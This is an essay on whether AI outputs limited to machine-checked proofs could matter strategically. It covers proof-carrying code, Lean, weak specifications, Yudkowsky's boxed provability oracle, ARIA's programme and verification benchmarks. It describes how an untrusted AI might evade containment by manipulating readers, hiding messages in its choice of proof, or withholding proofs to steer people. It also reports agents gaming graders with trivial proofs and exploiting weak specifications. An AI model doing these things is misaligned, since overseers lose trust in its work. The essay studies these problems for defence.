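# Can AI Outputs Limited to Machine-Checked Proofs Deliver Decisive Strategic Value?

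## What does it mean to accept only AI outputs that carry a proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input or situation that a model of the system covers. Testing, by contrast, tries some inputs and extrapolates to the rest. Computer scientists developed formal verification mainly to catch honest mistakes people make in software and chips. Some AI researchers now propose using it to get useful work out of an AI system that nobody trusts.

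The distrust arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and cannot yet tell by inspecting a trained system what it will do in a new situation. A system more able than its overseers could give them a program with a deliberately hidden flaw that even a careful reviewer might miss. Testing the AI beforehand can also miss problems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model could contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

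Under the proposal, people stop trying to settle whether the AI is trustworthy and demand a proof with each thing it makes. The procedure runs like this:

1. People write a *specification*, a precise, formal statement of the property they want proved. For a piece of software it might be "this program never reads memory outside its own buffer".
2. The untrusted AI searches for an output that has the property (a program, a chip design, a theorem) and for a *certificate*, meaning a proof or other evidence that a program can check mechanically, without trusting whoever produced it.
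3. A small trusted program, the *checker*, goes through the certificate and accepts or rejects it.
4. If the checker accepts, the output becomes a *certified output* and people may use it. They discard everything else, including whatever explanation the AI attached.

We call the last step the *proof-only restriction*: people use nothing an AI produces unless it is a certified output. This excludes most advice, summaries and plans, because nobody knows how to write their specifications. A rejected output may still be good, since rejection shows only that the AI has not proved it good. In exchange, the proved property holds regardless of the AI's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put this point strongly in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

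### Why checking can be easier than finding

The scheme is useful only because checking a proof often takes far less skill than finding it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before 83 works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. One solver might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Another might guess. The same multiplication checks the answer however the solver found it, and it would also expose a solver who lied. For suitably chosen 600-digit products, no ordinary computer can find the factors, but multiplying them is still nearly instant.

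Formal proofs are also much easier to check than to find. Each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so a checker only has to confirm each step, while a prover has to find the right steps among an enormous number of possible ones. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, and conclude that people need to understand only those lines, not the system or its proof. That is slightly too optimistic, because somebody also has to understand the specification.

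### Proof-carrying code and proof assistants

The idea of accepting only outputs that carry a proof is older than the worry about AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described a way to let untrusted programs run inside an operating system's kernel, the core that has full access to the machine. In their scheme, *proof-carrying code*, the kernel comes with a published safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that the program obeys it. They tested it on network packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on, written in hand-tuned assembly language. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to validate and had to be validated only once. After that, the filters needed no safety checks while running, and they ran faster than filters built with the rival techniques of the day. Necula and Lee reported that the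 main practical difficulty was generating the proofs, a task AI might now take over.

*Proof-Carrying Code*, a 1997 follow-up paper by Necula, shows why a supplier cannot cheat by attaching a proof of something else. A mechanical procedure turns the program and the policy into a single logical formula, and if that formula is true, the program keeps to the policy. The supplier computes the formula in order to prove it. The host computes it again independently and accepts only a proof of that formula. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and in the few cases where validation still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

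"Safe" here means only what the policy defines. Necula's worked example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. His policy requires the function to read only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to leave an integer in the result register. A function that returned 0 for every list would also satisfy that policy.

Mathematicians and programmers now do this kind of work in *proof assistants*, software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and a checker verifies them. The best known is Lean, created by Leonardo de Moura. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it has been more widely adopted than any earlier proof assistant. Lean's checker is called the kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating-system kernel. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that a person, an automated script or an AI may search for a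 proof, and the kernel checks the finished proof regardless, so bugs in the search do no harm. The kernel is also small enough that outsiders have written their own versions of it.

Lean's manual describes a procedure similar to the four steps above. Lean's developers consider two blue ticks in the editor sufficient for everyday work. For high-risk cases, among which they list "unaligned AI", they recommend that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and that a tool called comparator check the proof. Comparator builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, replays it through Lean's kernel or an independently written checker (or both), and confirms that the proved theorem matches the person's statement.

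Even a checked proof depends on a *trusted base*, the unproved things that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Lean's developers list the soundness of the logic, the comparator tool, the sandbox, the absence of a bug common to all the checkers used, and a theorem statement that means what its readers think. The checker belongs on the list because it can have bugs. The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug, now fixed, that could let a malicious program get a bogus proof of any statement accepted.

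For software, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the hardware and the supporting code. In early 2026, for example, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the result correct, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described as something nobody expected to be possible yet. A programmer then removed the theorems to hide that the code was verified, and set an AI agent to attack it with malformed inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that about 105 million runs turned up no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which the agents had proved nothing. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

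### A proof that succeeds while the specification fails

No checker can repair a specification that asks for the wrong thing. Sorting is the textbook case. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

*For every list L, the result of sort(L) is ordered,* where "ordered" means that no element is greater than the one after it.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. The AI could return a program that ignores its input and always outputs the empty list, along with a valid proof that the output is ordered. The empty list has no neighbouring elements, so no element is greater than the next. The checker accepts the proof, but the program is worthless because the specification didn't require it to keep the input's elements.

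Teachers of formal methods use several variants of this. Lecture notes from Northeastern University have a function that returns only the first element, which is likewise always ordered. In F*'s *Case Study* of the Quicksort algorithm, part of a tutorial for a programming language built for verification, the flaw is easier to miss: the specification permits a program to keep only one copy of a repeated number. Tightening the specification step by step looks like this for the list [3, 1, 3]:

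| What the specification requires of the result | A program that passes | Its result |
|---|---|---|
| It is a list | Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] |
| It is ordered | Always returns the empty list | [] |
| It is ordered and has the same values as the input | Sorts, but drops repeats | [1, 3] |
| It is ordered and has each value as many times as the input | Sorts | [1, 3, 3] |

The specification in the last row allows only one answer for each list, so it matches the intended result. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that takes a thousand years would still satisfy it.

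One of the compression library's main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Taken alone, this theorem leaves a similar gap, because it would also hold for a program that stored the data without shrinking it. Such gaps rarely matter with an honest programmer, who knows what sorting or compressing is for. An untrusted AI under pressure to produce something that passes can't be relied on to serve that purpose.

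### Three strengths of claim

"Proved" covers claims that depend on very different amounts of the world.

A mathematical theorem carries the strongest guarantee. If the logic is sound, the checker works and the statement means what it appears to mean, the theorem holds regardless of any facts about the physical world.

A property of code is proved relative to a model of the machine. Necula proved his guarantee for an abstract version of the DEC Alpha processor. If the physical chip had differed from that model, the program could have misbehaved even though the proof was valid. But chips and compilers are made by people and have written descriptions, so engineers can make these models quite accurate and correct them when they turn out to be wrong.

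A proof about a physical system is weaker still, because it holds only relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of the part of the world the system acts on. Control engineers do produce such proofs, including barrier certificates. But proving that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian requires a description of roads, sensors, weather and pedestrians, and no one knows exactly how pedestrians will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how an unreliable world model weakens the guarantee. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then the system will satisfy its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 99 percent after ten steps and about 37 percent after a thousand. These are lower bounds, so the car may well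 do better, but 37 percent is far less certainty than most people expect from a proof.

### Guaranteed-safe AI, and which thing to prove safe

Much of the current discussion starts with *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper groups a family of proposals under the name *guaranteed-safe AI*. Each proposal has a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, but the framework also admits sound upper bounds on the probability of failure and some weaker assurances. Accepting only proofs is at the strict end of this range, and for pure mathematics it requires no world model.

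One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This seems right, and it is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't provide a good model of human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to build one that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

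Their framework leaves open whether the proof covers the AI system "or its output". Proving something about the AI itself would mean showing, say, that a neural network with billions of learned parameters never deceives its users. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy to verify easily. They would rather have neural networks discover algorithms and write ordinary code with proofs attached, and then run that code. A proof about the output covers only the program or theorem the network produces, and the network stays as opaque as before. The distinction is less clear when the output is itself a controller that goes on making decisions, but even then the proof concerns the controller, not the network that made it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an especially pure case, an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and may do nothing except add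 proved facts to a library.

The proof-only restriction belongs to this second aim, and at least one large funder has moved towards it. Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme first focused on assurance for the control of physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had planned for and that the programme would widen to software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes the current plan, a toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to produce formally verified artifacts in bulk.

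People already follow much of this procedure for theorems and some software. Its safety comes from discarding whatever nobody can specify or the AI cannot prove, and that may include most of what makes a powerful AI worth having. Would the outputs that pass the checker change how the arrival of advanced AI goes, or would they only give the world better software and more mathematics?

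## What would count as strategically decisive value?

Better software and more mathematics would be valuable anyway, but they have *strategically decisive value* only if they help enough to change the outcome of the transition to advanced AI, not just improve some sector. There is no agreed measure of this. The strictest standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. His short dialogue about an AI allowed to output only proofs concludes that such an AI might be safe but would be useless.

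### The provability oracle

Two characters, Alice and Bob, argue about building an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Alice thinks an oracle is obviously safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob replies that it is safe only if its builders can give it the sole goal of answering questions, which is hard to formalize. He also thinks an oracle gives up too much capability. He argues that an AI able to build nanotechnology, or molecule-sized machines, could protect people from the next dangerous AI, at least for a time. An oracle could do this only by writing the code for such an AI, and an oracle that could write that code would be no easier to make safe.

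Alice responds by restricting the oracle further, and Bob objects each time:

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | It might alter the radio signal in ways nobody foresaw |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
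| Nobody tells it about people | It can deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in only a few bits | It can signal through the timing of its answers |
| People fix the timing, and ask it only which of two policies is better | Its choice could steer the world towards a hostile AI |
| It outputs only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which go to a verifier that prints 0 or 1 and is then destroyed with thermite | The system might work, but it is now useless |

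The theorems in the last row are statements in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms are the usual basis for ordinary mathematics. This is where the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* gets its name. Since people choose the statement, the AI can affect only whether the oracle outputs a 1.

Alice protests that they could ask about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's researchers almost never had an exact theorem in mind whose truth they couldn't determine, and when they did, the situation lasted perhaps seven days. Most of their work was thinking up the theorems. He says the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only "maybe a week or a month".

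Alice finally suggests letting the oracle propose theorems too, for instance by outlining an AI design and proving something about it. Bob refuses because an AI that picks its own theorems has many ways to influence how people build later AIs, and it could hide a trap in the design.

### What the restrictions cost

Each restriction on an AI closes a channel it could use for harm, but people would have used the same channel to get something valuable. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. The argument depends on there being competitors, because if only one group could ever build advanced AI, it could keep a weak, safe system indefinitely. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five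 others will be able to as well.

Yudkowsky also claims that an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop others from building a dangerous one. The proof-only restriction avoids this problem because it filters the AI's output without limiting how capable developers can make the AI. But *AGI Ruin* also argues against filters. If an AI's plan achieves something people couldn't achieve themselves, it relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its consequences by inspecting it. He concludes that there is no output people could check and then safely use to save the world.

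A machine-checked proof partly answers Yudkowsky's argument, because people can rely on the theorem without following the proof. But the theorem covers only the consequences that the specification mentions. Those can be most of what users of a compression library care about, but they would be very little of what matters in a plan to shut down other people's AI projects, and nobody knows how to write down the rest. Yudkowsky's argument therefore looks strong against plans that act on the open world and much weaker against software. However, software may not be able to decide the outcome, no matter how much is proved about it.

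### Pivotal acts

Bob is applying the standard of what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, an action that lastingly removes the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and means it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act requires. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* notes that readers could still take the passage as advising AI developers to destroy other people's hardware, and objects to that advice.

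Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, gives a wider definition. It counts any good event that settles the outcome or drastically raises the chance of a good one. Its illustration is a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones catastrophic, and dealing continues until an ace or some other card stops it. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1 percent is not pivotal either. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are not pivotal, while a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

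The Arbital entry is strict in order to keep people from stretching the term. Almost anything helps a little with something that helps with AI safety, so a researcher attached to a project can always find a chain of reasons why it matters. The entry excludes benefits that are one input among many into a large pool, such as general mathematical progress. To show that a certified output meets this standard, someone would have to name the output and trace the steps from its use to a world that is out of danger, or in far less of it. However, the card metaphor doesn't settle whether a rise from 50 to 70 percent would count, and an honest case for certified outputs might well show a gain of about that size.

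### Replies to Bob

Arbital concedes that a reader might still think of a spectacularly clever use for the oracle, which MIRI would then make a high research priority. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* looks for such a use. It first observes that a box that prints only 0 or 1 can still deliver a complete design. Suppose engineers can state formally what they want from a chip. They ask whether a valid design shorter than a million bits exists, then whether one shorter than half a million exists, and so on until they know the length of the shortest. Then they ask whether a valid design of that length starts with 0, and continue bit by bit. If they always take the first valid design in alphabetical order, the AI cannot choose which one comes out.

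Some of these answers are negative ("no shorter design exists"), and a negative answer may have no short certificate. The essay proposes *interactive proofs* for such cases. A verifier with little computing power asks the powerful but untrusted prover a series of questions, using random numbers that the prover can't see. Computer scientists have shown that this lets the verifier confirm answers to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes a very long time. It is unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

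The essay then ranks what people could do with such an oracle:

| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding vulnerabilities, breaking ciphers | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Improving AI capability | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |

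The uses people know how to specify are the ones least likely to be pivotal. The essay ranks nanotechnology highest for importance, but someone would first have to write a mathematical specification of a molecular machine and of how to make it, and nobody has shown how hard that is. The essay does show that the box can produce designs as well as yes-or-no answers, which weakens Bob's claim that the box is useless, but by the essay's own ranking it doesn't refute him.

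It also identifies a flaw it calls potentially fatal. The AI can always fail to answer, and nobody can tell whether it couldn't or wouldn't. By supplying some proofs and withholding others, it could steer people from one line of questions to another, towards a plan it prefers. People could compare several different AIs or commit in advance to a sequence of questions, but that requires them to have a workable plan before they start.

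Dalrymple, who wrote the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, proposes a similar arrangement in *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. People pose a problem with a single best solution, and the AI must prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists. The checker releases the solution but destroys the proof, because a theorem can have many proofs and the AI could hide a message in its choice of one. Unlike Alice, Dalrymple wants to use the solutions for ordinary engineering, such as controllers for power grids.

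That difference matters more than how clever the boxed AI is. Bob's "week or a month" is an estimate from memory about a single, unusually abstract field, where researchers were still looking for the right concepts. Programmers often know exactly what they would like to prove, for instance that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but the proof has taken too much work. So his complaint about missing theorems applies poorly to software, even if it still holds for alignment research. His other complaint, that the result is only one more contribution to a large pool, applies fully to software.

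### Enough benefit that rivals prefer to wait

Certified outputs could also be decisive if they made it worthwhile for competing developers and governments to hold back voluntarily. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a route on which people would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Rivals could rationally agree to follow this route if scientists agreed that it would make the world safe against rogue AI in under 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

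Dalrymple claims that guaranteed-safe systems could turn the race for advanced AI from a *prisoner's dilemma* into a *stag hunt*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither cooperates. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other joins in, and the hare otherwise.

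Dalrymple's worked example assumes a ten-year wait, during which the guaranteed systems yield 16.9 percent of what unconstrained AI would, and discounts future income at 5.33 percent a year. If unconstrained AI would be worth the same amount every year, the first ten years account for about 40 percent of its total discounted value and later years for about 60 percent. Those who wait keep 16.9 percent of the 40, which is about 7, plus the whole 60, for a total of roughly 66 percent, the figure in his appendix.

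Suppose that racing ahead carries a 50 percent risk of an accident that destroys all value. Dalrymple argues for even odds when there is no ground for confidence either way. A player who races while the other waits can then expect about 50 percent of the full value, less than the 66 percent from waiting, ignoring the smaller accident risk on the safe route. With a 15-year wait and 5 percent of the value, the same calculation gives about 49 percent for waiting, which is almost break-even and probably explains why he set the limits there.

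The economic benefit during the wait adds little to the value of waiting, which would still be about 60 percent if the guaranteed systems earned nothing for ten years. The players agree to wait because they believe that after ten years they can safely have everything. They must also believe that racing is very dangerous. If they put the risk of an accident at 20 percent, racing is worth 80 percent and the agreement fails. Dalrymple's own sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern, with a prisoner's dilemma at low accident risk and a stag hunt at higher risk.

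On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he estimated that players could agree to wait about 12 years, or much longer if they discounted the future less. He also said nobody would give up 10 percent economic growth entirely, but they might accept special-purpose systems covering 15 percent of the economy. Evidence for this standard would include measured returns from such systems, for example in power grids or clinical trials. It would also have to include signs that rivals take the danger seriously and can tell whether the others are waiting.

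### Enough resilience to survive more failures

Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, wants to use AI-written proofs to make software, hardware and infrastructure secure, so that society better withstands attacks and accidents. This goal, set out in the programme's second thesis (Ammann, 2026, *Safeguarded AI*), requires no agreement between rivals.

A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* expects most AI safety to come from many layers of defence rather than one heroic intervention. Engineers make nuclear power plants safe this way, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread. Another participant replies that advanced AI may be an exception to such rules of thumb, and that people who rely on them too heavily will die. A third says that a single decisive act may not be necessary, but that people could keep adding vaguely helpful plans without ever ending the period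 of danger.

Whether resilience is decisive depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI causes fifty serious incidents before people learn to control it, each with an independent 2 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all fifty is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If hardened systems cut the risk per incident by a tenth, to 1.8 percent, that chance rises only to about 40 percent. If they cut it to 0.2 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent, which resembles a pivotal change in Arbital's sense. These figures are invented, and the incidents wouldn't really be independent, because a capable attacker would look for whatever the proofs left uncovered. But they show that evidence of decisive value would have to be large reductions in successful attacks on whole systems, lasting as attackers improve, rather than a list of verified components.

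### Time for other work

Delay alone doesn't satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, and *Pivotal acts means something specific* criticizes stretching "pivotal act" to cover anything that holds back advanced AI for a few years. One reply in the discussion argues that a delay can count if somebody has a plan for using it, so six years are enough for a plan that needs six years. Its writer still prefers acts that allow as much delay as necessary, because promises to finish something very new within a fixed time often fail.

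Arbital accepts buying time as decisive in an extreme case. Its example is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so one day outside gives them about 27 years of work. The researchers might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing anyone.

Dalrymple sees a use for smaller amounts of time. He describes a middle period, in which AI is too dangerous to connect to the internet or even talk to but people can still contain it, and a later one in which containment is hopeless. His median guess was that the middle period would last six or seven years if developers keep scaling up as usual. During it, contained AI would supply certified outputs that strengthen society's defences. The later period would require AI that behaves well in any situation, which containment can't provide. Someone who claims that certified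 outputs gain time should therefore say how many years they add, and what work would be finished only because of those extra years.

### How ARIA changed its standard

ARIA's programme has already moved from one of these standards to another. It has about £60 million in funding, according to Ammann's profile at MATS, a research training programme. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis aimed for a worldwide scientific consensus on deploying powerful AI through a *gatekeeper*, a system that works out the consequences of an AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems that could use them, and applications to demonstrate the value of the result. The plan also included work on resilience, which rivals would do while they waited.

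Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA published in November 2025, he said he would probably not have chosen any team, because he now expected commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also expected AI to change society sooner, which favoured fields where results come quickly. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators now use the internet for communications that once went through dedicated wires.

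Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann by the end of April 2026, after almost three years in charge (ARIA, 2026). In her May thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools and limits the first applications to cybersecurity. She also gives up on the original route to decisive value, writing that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will work on societal resilience instead.

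This makes success less dependent on a few powerful actors. A water company can install a verified firewall whether or not rival AI developers agree on anything. But a great many companies would have to do so, and the programme's measures of success don't show when enough of them have. Ammann looks for verified systems that users can compare with existing ones, tools that others build on, and a shift in what experts believe is achievable. The programme could achieve all of these while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. She also leaves open how much useful work people can get from AI systems that aren't well aligned, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

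## What can AI systems produce with proofs attached today?

Ammann's plan for ARIA relies on AI agents that can produce verified software in large quantities. By late 2026, agents could produce verified single functions fairly reliably, and often small libraries, if people supplied the specifications. They completed larger pieces of software much less often.

### Single functions

Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a checker can score. Typically the AI receives a specification and must return a program, a proof or both. Early scores were very low. On CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small problems in Lean, language models solved only about one from start to finish, according to Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026).

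Agents now do far better, partly because they can read the checker's error messages and try again. Wei and colleagues had a language model write Java controllers for two robots and an underwater vehicle, and ran verifiers on formal models extracted from the code. When they fed the verifiers' output back to the model, all 15 runs ended with verified code, compared with none of 30 single attempts.

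The newest function-level scores are close to the maximum. *VeriBase* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that verified 3,835 of 4,191 small coding tasks (91.5 percent). *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, another set of small Lean problems, by proving or disproving each statement. The system uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. It lets an agent delegate parts of a proof to other agents, which can delegate in turn, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

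Proofs about programs are harder when they must account for the limits of computer arithmetic. For example, a function that averages two 32-bit numbers by computing (a + b)/2 fails when both are three billion, because their sum exceeds the 32-bit maximum of 4,294,967,295, even though the average would fit. A proof has to rule out every such failure. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test by translating programs from Rust, a widely used programming language, into Lean in a way that makes these failures explicit. Their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, with half an hour for each. The pipeline deliberately generates some false statements, so some of the other 946 may be false, and the prover probably failed on fewer than 47 percent of the true ones.

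### Why 87 percent of the proofs gives 63 percent of the software

Most useful software consists of many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested whether agents could verify whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. The researchers translated parts of 43 existing projects into Lean. Thirty were Python libraries, for jobs such as handling internet addresses, and thirteen were projects already written in verification languages. The translations contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove, and the researchers reviewed every specification by hand.

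Each agent had 90 minutes per repository. In one version of the test, it had to write both the code and the proofs, and in the other, only the proofs for code it was given.

| Model | Repositories completed, writing code and proofs | Repositories completed, writing proofs only | Model cost of the code-and-proof runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 | $2,865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | $1,983 |
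| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 | $928 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | $633 |

GPT-5.5 at its highest effort proved 87.3 percent of the specifications when it also wrote the code, but it completed only 63 percent of the repositories. Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories as successes because a missing proof can mean the agent's code violates the specification.

The 343 unproved specifications all fall in 16 repositories, and nine of those have more than ten each. If the failures were independent, the gap would be far wider. An agent with an 87.3 percent chance of proving each specification would finish an average repository, which has 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 attempts (0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002).

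The failures cluster because many specifications in a repository need the same missing idea, usually an *invariant*, a fact that stays true through every step a program can take. One repository contains a "piggy bank", a program that holds money on a blockchain. It has 23 specifications, and every model proved the same 17 and failed the same six, with or without supplied code. Each of the 17 concerns a single action, and an agent can prove it by going through the possible cases. One example is that inserting a negative amount fails. The other six concern every state the program could reach. One requires the balance the program records to match the money it holds whenever no payments are pending. To prove that, an agent has to find a fact that is true at the start, show that every possible action preserves it, and show that the balance claim follows from it, but no agent found such a fact.

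Agents that completed a repository usually built a *lemma library*, a collection of intermediate theorems that several proofs share. When they wrote both code and proofs, a median of 74 percent of their proof lines went into these theorems. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.5's finished proofs to estimate how long a chain of intermediate theorems each specification needed. In the other runs that required writing code, agents proved 84 percent of the specifications that needed no intermediate theorem and 51 percent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

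Some of the failures reflect strict grading. For a library that encodes data in 58 characters, GPT-5.5 got no credit for 28 of 53 specifications because it used the compiler to check all 58 cases of a claim, and the rules required Lean's kernel to check them. The claim was true, but accepting the proof would have meant trusting the compiler as well as the kernel.

Other rejections were more serious. While Ye and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent was asked to write a shortest-path program. The agent defined the function in its proofs as "whatever the right answer is", which made every proof trivial, and attached separate code for the computer to run. That code matched the reference program on 20,440 test graphs, so it was probably correct, but the agent had proved nothing about it. The grader now rejects this trick. People who adopt a proof-only restriction would need the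 same protection, because a valid proof is useless if it is about a program other than the one they run.

An agent can also legitimately make its job easier by replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that satisfies the same specifications. Ye and colleagues found five such cases. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms, but the resulting programs were less efficient.

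These scores will date quickly, and they don't cover Fable 5 or other newer models. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting, at about three times the cost, increased the number of repositories it completed from 2 to 27, and both Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out. Twenty-seven is therefore better read as a minimum for current systems than as a limit. The ten repositories that no model completed in either version are stronger evidence of difficulty, since the models tended to fail on the same specifications.

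### Where the specifications come from

In Vero, people supplied the specifications, but an existing program can sometimes serve as the specification instead. If an AI translates a program into another language, the specification is that the translation behaves like the original, and software can generate that statement.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* applies this idea to *Logical Foundations*, a textbook with 1,276 definitions and theorem statements written for the proof assistant Rocq. AI agents translated 1,237 of them (97 percent) into Lean and proved each translation equivalent to the original. The remaining 39 were six very hard statements and 33 others that those six blocked. The company's staff solved the six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the other 33.

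Theorem Labs claims a 350-fold speed-up in verification, but this compares the 15 hours with the company's own estimate that people would have needed two and a half years. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not building the tool. The textbook also supplied much of the structure that agents had to find for themselves in Vero, and the company gave the agents each statement's prerequisites already translated and verified. No model succeeded when it had to handle more than nine prerequisites at once.

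*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses an existing program in a similar way: agents search for a faster version and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. Both methods preserve the original's behaviour, including any mistakes. They suit a company that wants to move old code to a safer language, but they don't show whether the old code did the right thing.

New behaviour needs a new specification, and agents are much worse at writing those. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) took 500 real problem reports from Python projects and built a formal specification of the correct fix for each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0 percent of the problems unaided and 95.1 percent when given the correct specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify its fix against that, it did no better than unaided. The faulty specifications usually constrained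 only part of the required behaviour, like the sorting specification that allowed an empty list.

Ma and colleagues report that only 56 percent of these specifications passed an audit. That figure may be too high, because they also report that 51 percent of the specifications from solved problems and 92 percent of those from unsolved ones failed, which would mean that fewer than half passed overall. Their proofs also depend on more assumptions than Vero's. The verifier checks a formal version of the new code and assumes certain facts about the functions it calls. Tests and AI auditors then check that the formal version and the assumptions match the real Python. The average fix is only 14 lines long.

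Weak specifications can also inflate scores. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, partly because the models exploited specifications that didn't require the intended solution. After Tan removed the weak tasks and changed the training, the pass rate rose only from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

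### Security software

Tobias Philipp, who works at the German company secunet, tried the approach on the kind of software attackers target. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how his agents wrote cryptographic routines, programs for encrypted connections and a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The agents worked mostly in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for verification. Philipp gave high-level direction and reviewed the specifications but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

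The verifier confirmed 49,280 *proof obligations*, the individual facts that together establish the stated properties. This sounds like more than it is. One obligation may show only that a single array access stays within bounds, and 5,039 of them belong to a data structure that a person wrote and specified. What the agents proved also varied a good deal:

| Software | Main property proved | Other checks |
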